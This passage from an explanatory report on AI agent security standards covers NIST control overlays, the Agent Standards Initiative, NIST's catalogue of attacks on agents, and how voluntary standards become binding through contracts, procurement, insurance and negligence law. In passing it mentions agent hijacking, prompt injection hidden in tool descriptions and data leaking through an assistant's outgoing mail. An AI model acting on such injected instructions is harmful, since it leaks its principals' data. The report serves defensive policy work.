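For AC-6 (least privilege), the outline adds an explanation that an organisation should identify the minimum access rights for "users, services, models, and pipelines", which makes clear that the control isn't limited to staff accounts. NIST planned to add explanations to all eleven sample controls in the outline's summary table and fill in a value for one (vulnerability scanning), but not to change any of the requirements themselves. On this evidence, an overlay is mostly guidance on applying existing controls, although NIST did ask reviewers whether it should add controls that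 SP 800-53 lacks.

The outline covers predictive AI, such as a system that scores job applicants from their CVs. Some of its proposed controls would carry over to agents better than others. One prevents data from leaving a system, as the furniture maker's block on outgoing mail is meant to do. Another restricts inputs to trusted sources, but the purchasing assistant couldn't fully comply because its job is to read mail from outsiders. An overlay for agents will need to specify what to do when untrusted input is unavoidable.

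NIST hasn't announced a draft of that overlay. Its project page, updated on 20 October 2026, still lists single agents and groups of agents as proposed use cases. In its January outline, NIST put both in the last of five volumes, IR 8605D, and said it expected to finish the series in 2027 if resources allow. It also promised drafts of the first two volumes by June 2026, but the project page still offers only the outline, and NIST's *News & Updates* lists no overlay draft from 21 August to 2 December. A final version for agents in 2027 therefore looks optimistic.

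### The Agent Standards Initiative and the new catalogue

CAISI, the NIST centre now called CAISSI, launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), the initiative is meant to support industry-led standards and open protocols for agents, probably covering security controls, identity, testing, and ways for agents from different vendors to work together. NIST's design tenets on agent identity come from a related project.

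The initiative began when CAISI asked companies for evidence on how to secure agents, with answers due by 9 March. MeriTalk reports that it asked about hijacking and about uncompromised models that still threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. CAISI limited the request to agents that can make lasting changes outside their own system. The purchasing assistant would qualify because the emails it sends can't be reliably recalled. Guidance based on the answers could cover accidents as well as attacks, unlike NIST's catalogue of attacks.

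NIST published a draft of the catalogue's next edition, SP 2400-102, on 9 November 2026. Vassilev and colleagues are accepting comments until 18 December. In its announcement, NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agents and their mitigations, and that it adds an index of these attacks to make precise references easier. The index could affect later documents. The overlay template has a field for the number of the relevant attack, and the January outline takes those numbers from the 2025 edition. If the agent overlay uses the new index, an auditor could trace a control, such as a limit on outgoing mail, to a particular attack on agents.

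Like the current edition and the October key practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, the final version will be voluntary guidance.

### How voluntary standards acquire force

Pillsbury observes that NIST's frameworks aren't binding regulations but often influence procurement and what supervisors expect, especially in finance. A voluntary document can become binding on a company in several ways. The best-documented examples come from ordinary security, but the same methods would work for AI agents.

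A contract can make a voluntary standard binding. Shops that accept payment cards have to meet PCI DSS, a private security standard, under their agreements with banks and card companies. The furniture maker's customers could likewise require it by contract to follow EN 304 223, which would make every "shall" in the standard enforceable between the parties.

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of models, tools and components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. They must base these terms on the "generally acknowledged state of the art", for which a published standard is an obvious source. The rule exempts free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models. A provider could therefore connect its agent to an exempt tool without any agreement, even though a tool's description can contain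 a prompt injection.

Cloud companies that want to sell to US federal agencies generally need authorisation under FedRAMP, whose established route uses baselines from SP 800-53. No law makes a private company follow SP 800-53, but a company that doesn't may lose federal agencies as customers. The General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of federal agencies, has sought comments on a draft AI clause about safeguarding data, according to Executive Gov. The overlays could also become binding if agencies wrote them into contracts.

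**Insurance.** An insurer can ask about a control before it agrees to cover a company, and the company can lose its policy if its answer is wrong. In 2022, the US insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a cyber policy because its customer, International Control Services, had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. The furniture maker would run a similar risk if someone had switched off the approval screen and the company still told an insurer that a buyer approves every message to a new address.

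AIUC has tried to apply this model to agents by combining its AIUC-1 certificate with liability insurance. The insurer then risks its own money when it decides how demanding the tests should be, though it also has an incentive to sell policies.

In a negligence suit, a court may ask whether the company took reasonable care, and a published standard can be evidence of what was reasonable. Ohio's 2018 Data Protection Act goes further. It gives a business a defence against certain data breach claims if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as SP 800-53 or the ISO/IEC 27000 family. The defence covers information about individuals, so it wouldn't apply to a leaked price list.

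Following common practice doesn't always protect a company from liability. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about barges lost in a storm, a US appeals court held the tugs' owners liable because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court decided that an entire industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A supplier whose prices leaked could likewise argue that the furniture maker should have had an inexpensive block on outgoing mail, even if hardly any other furniture maker had one.
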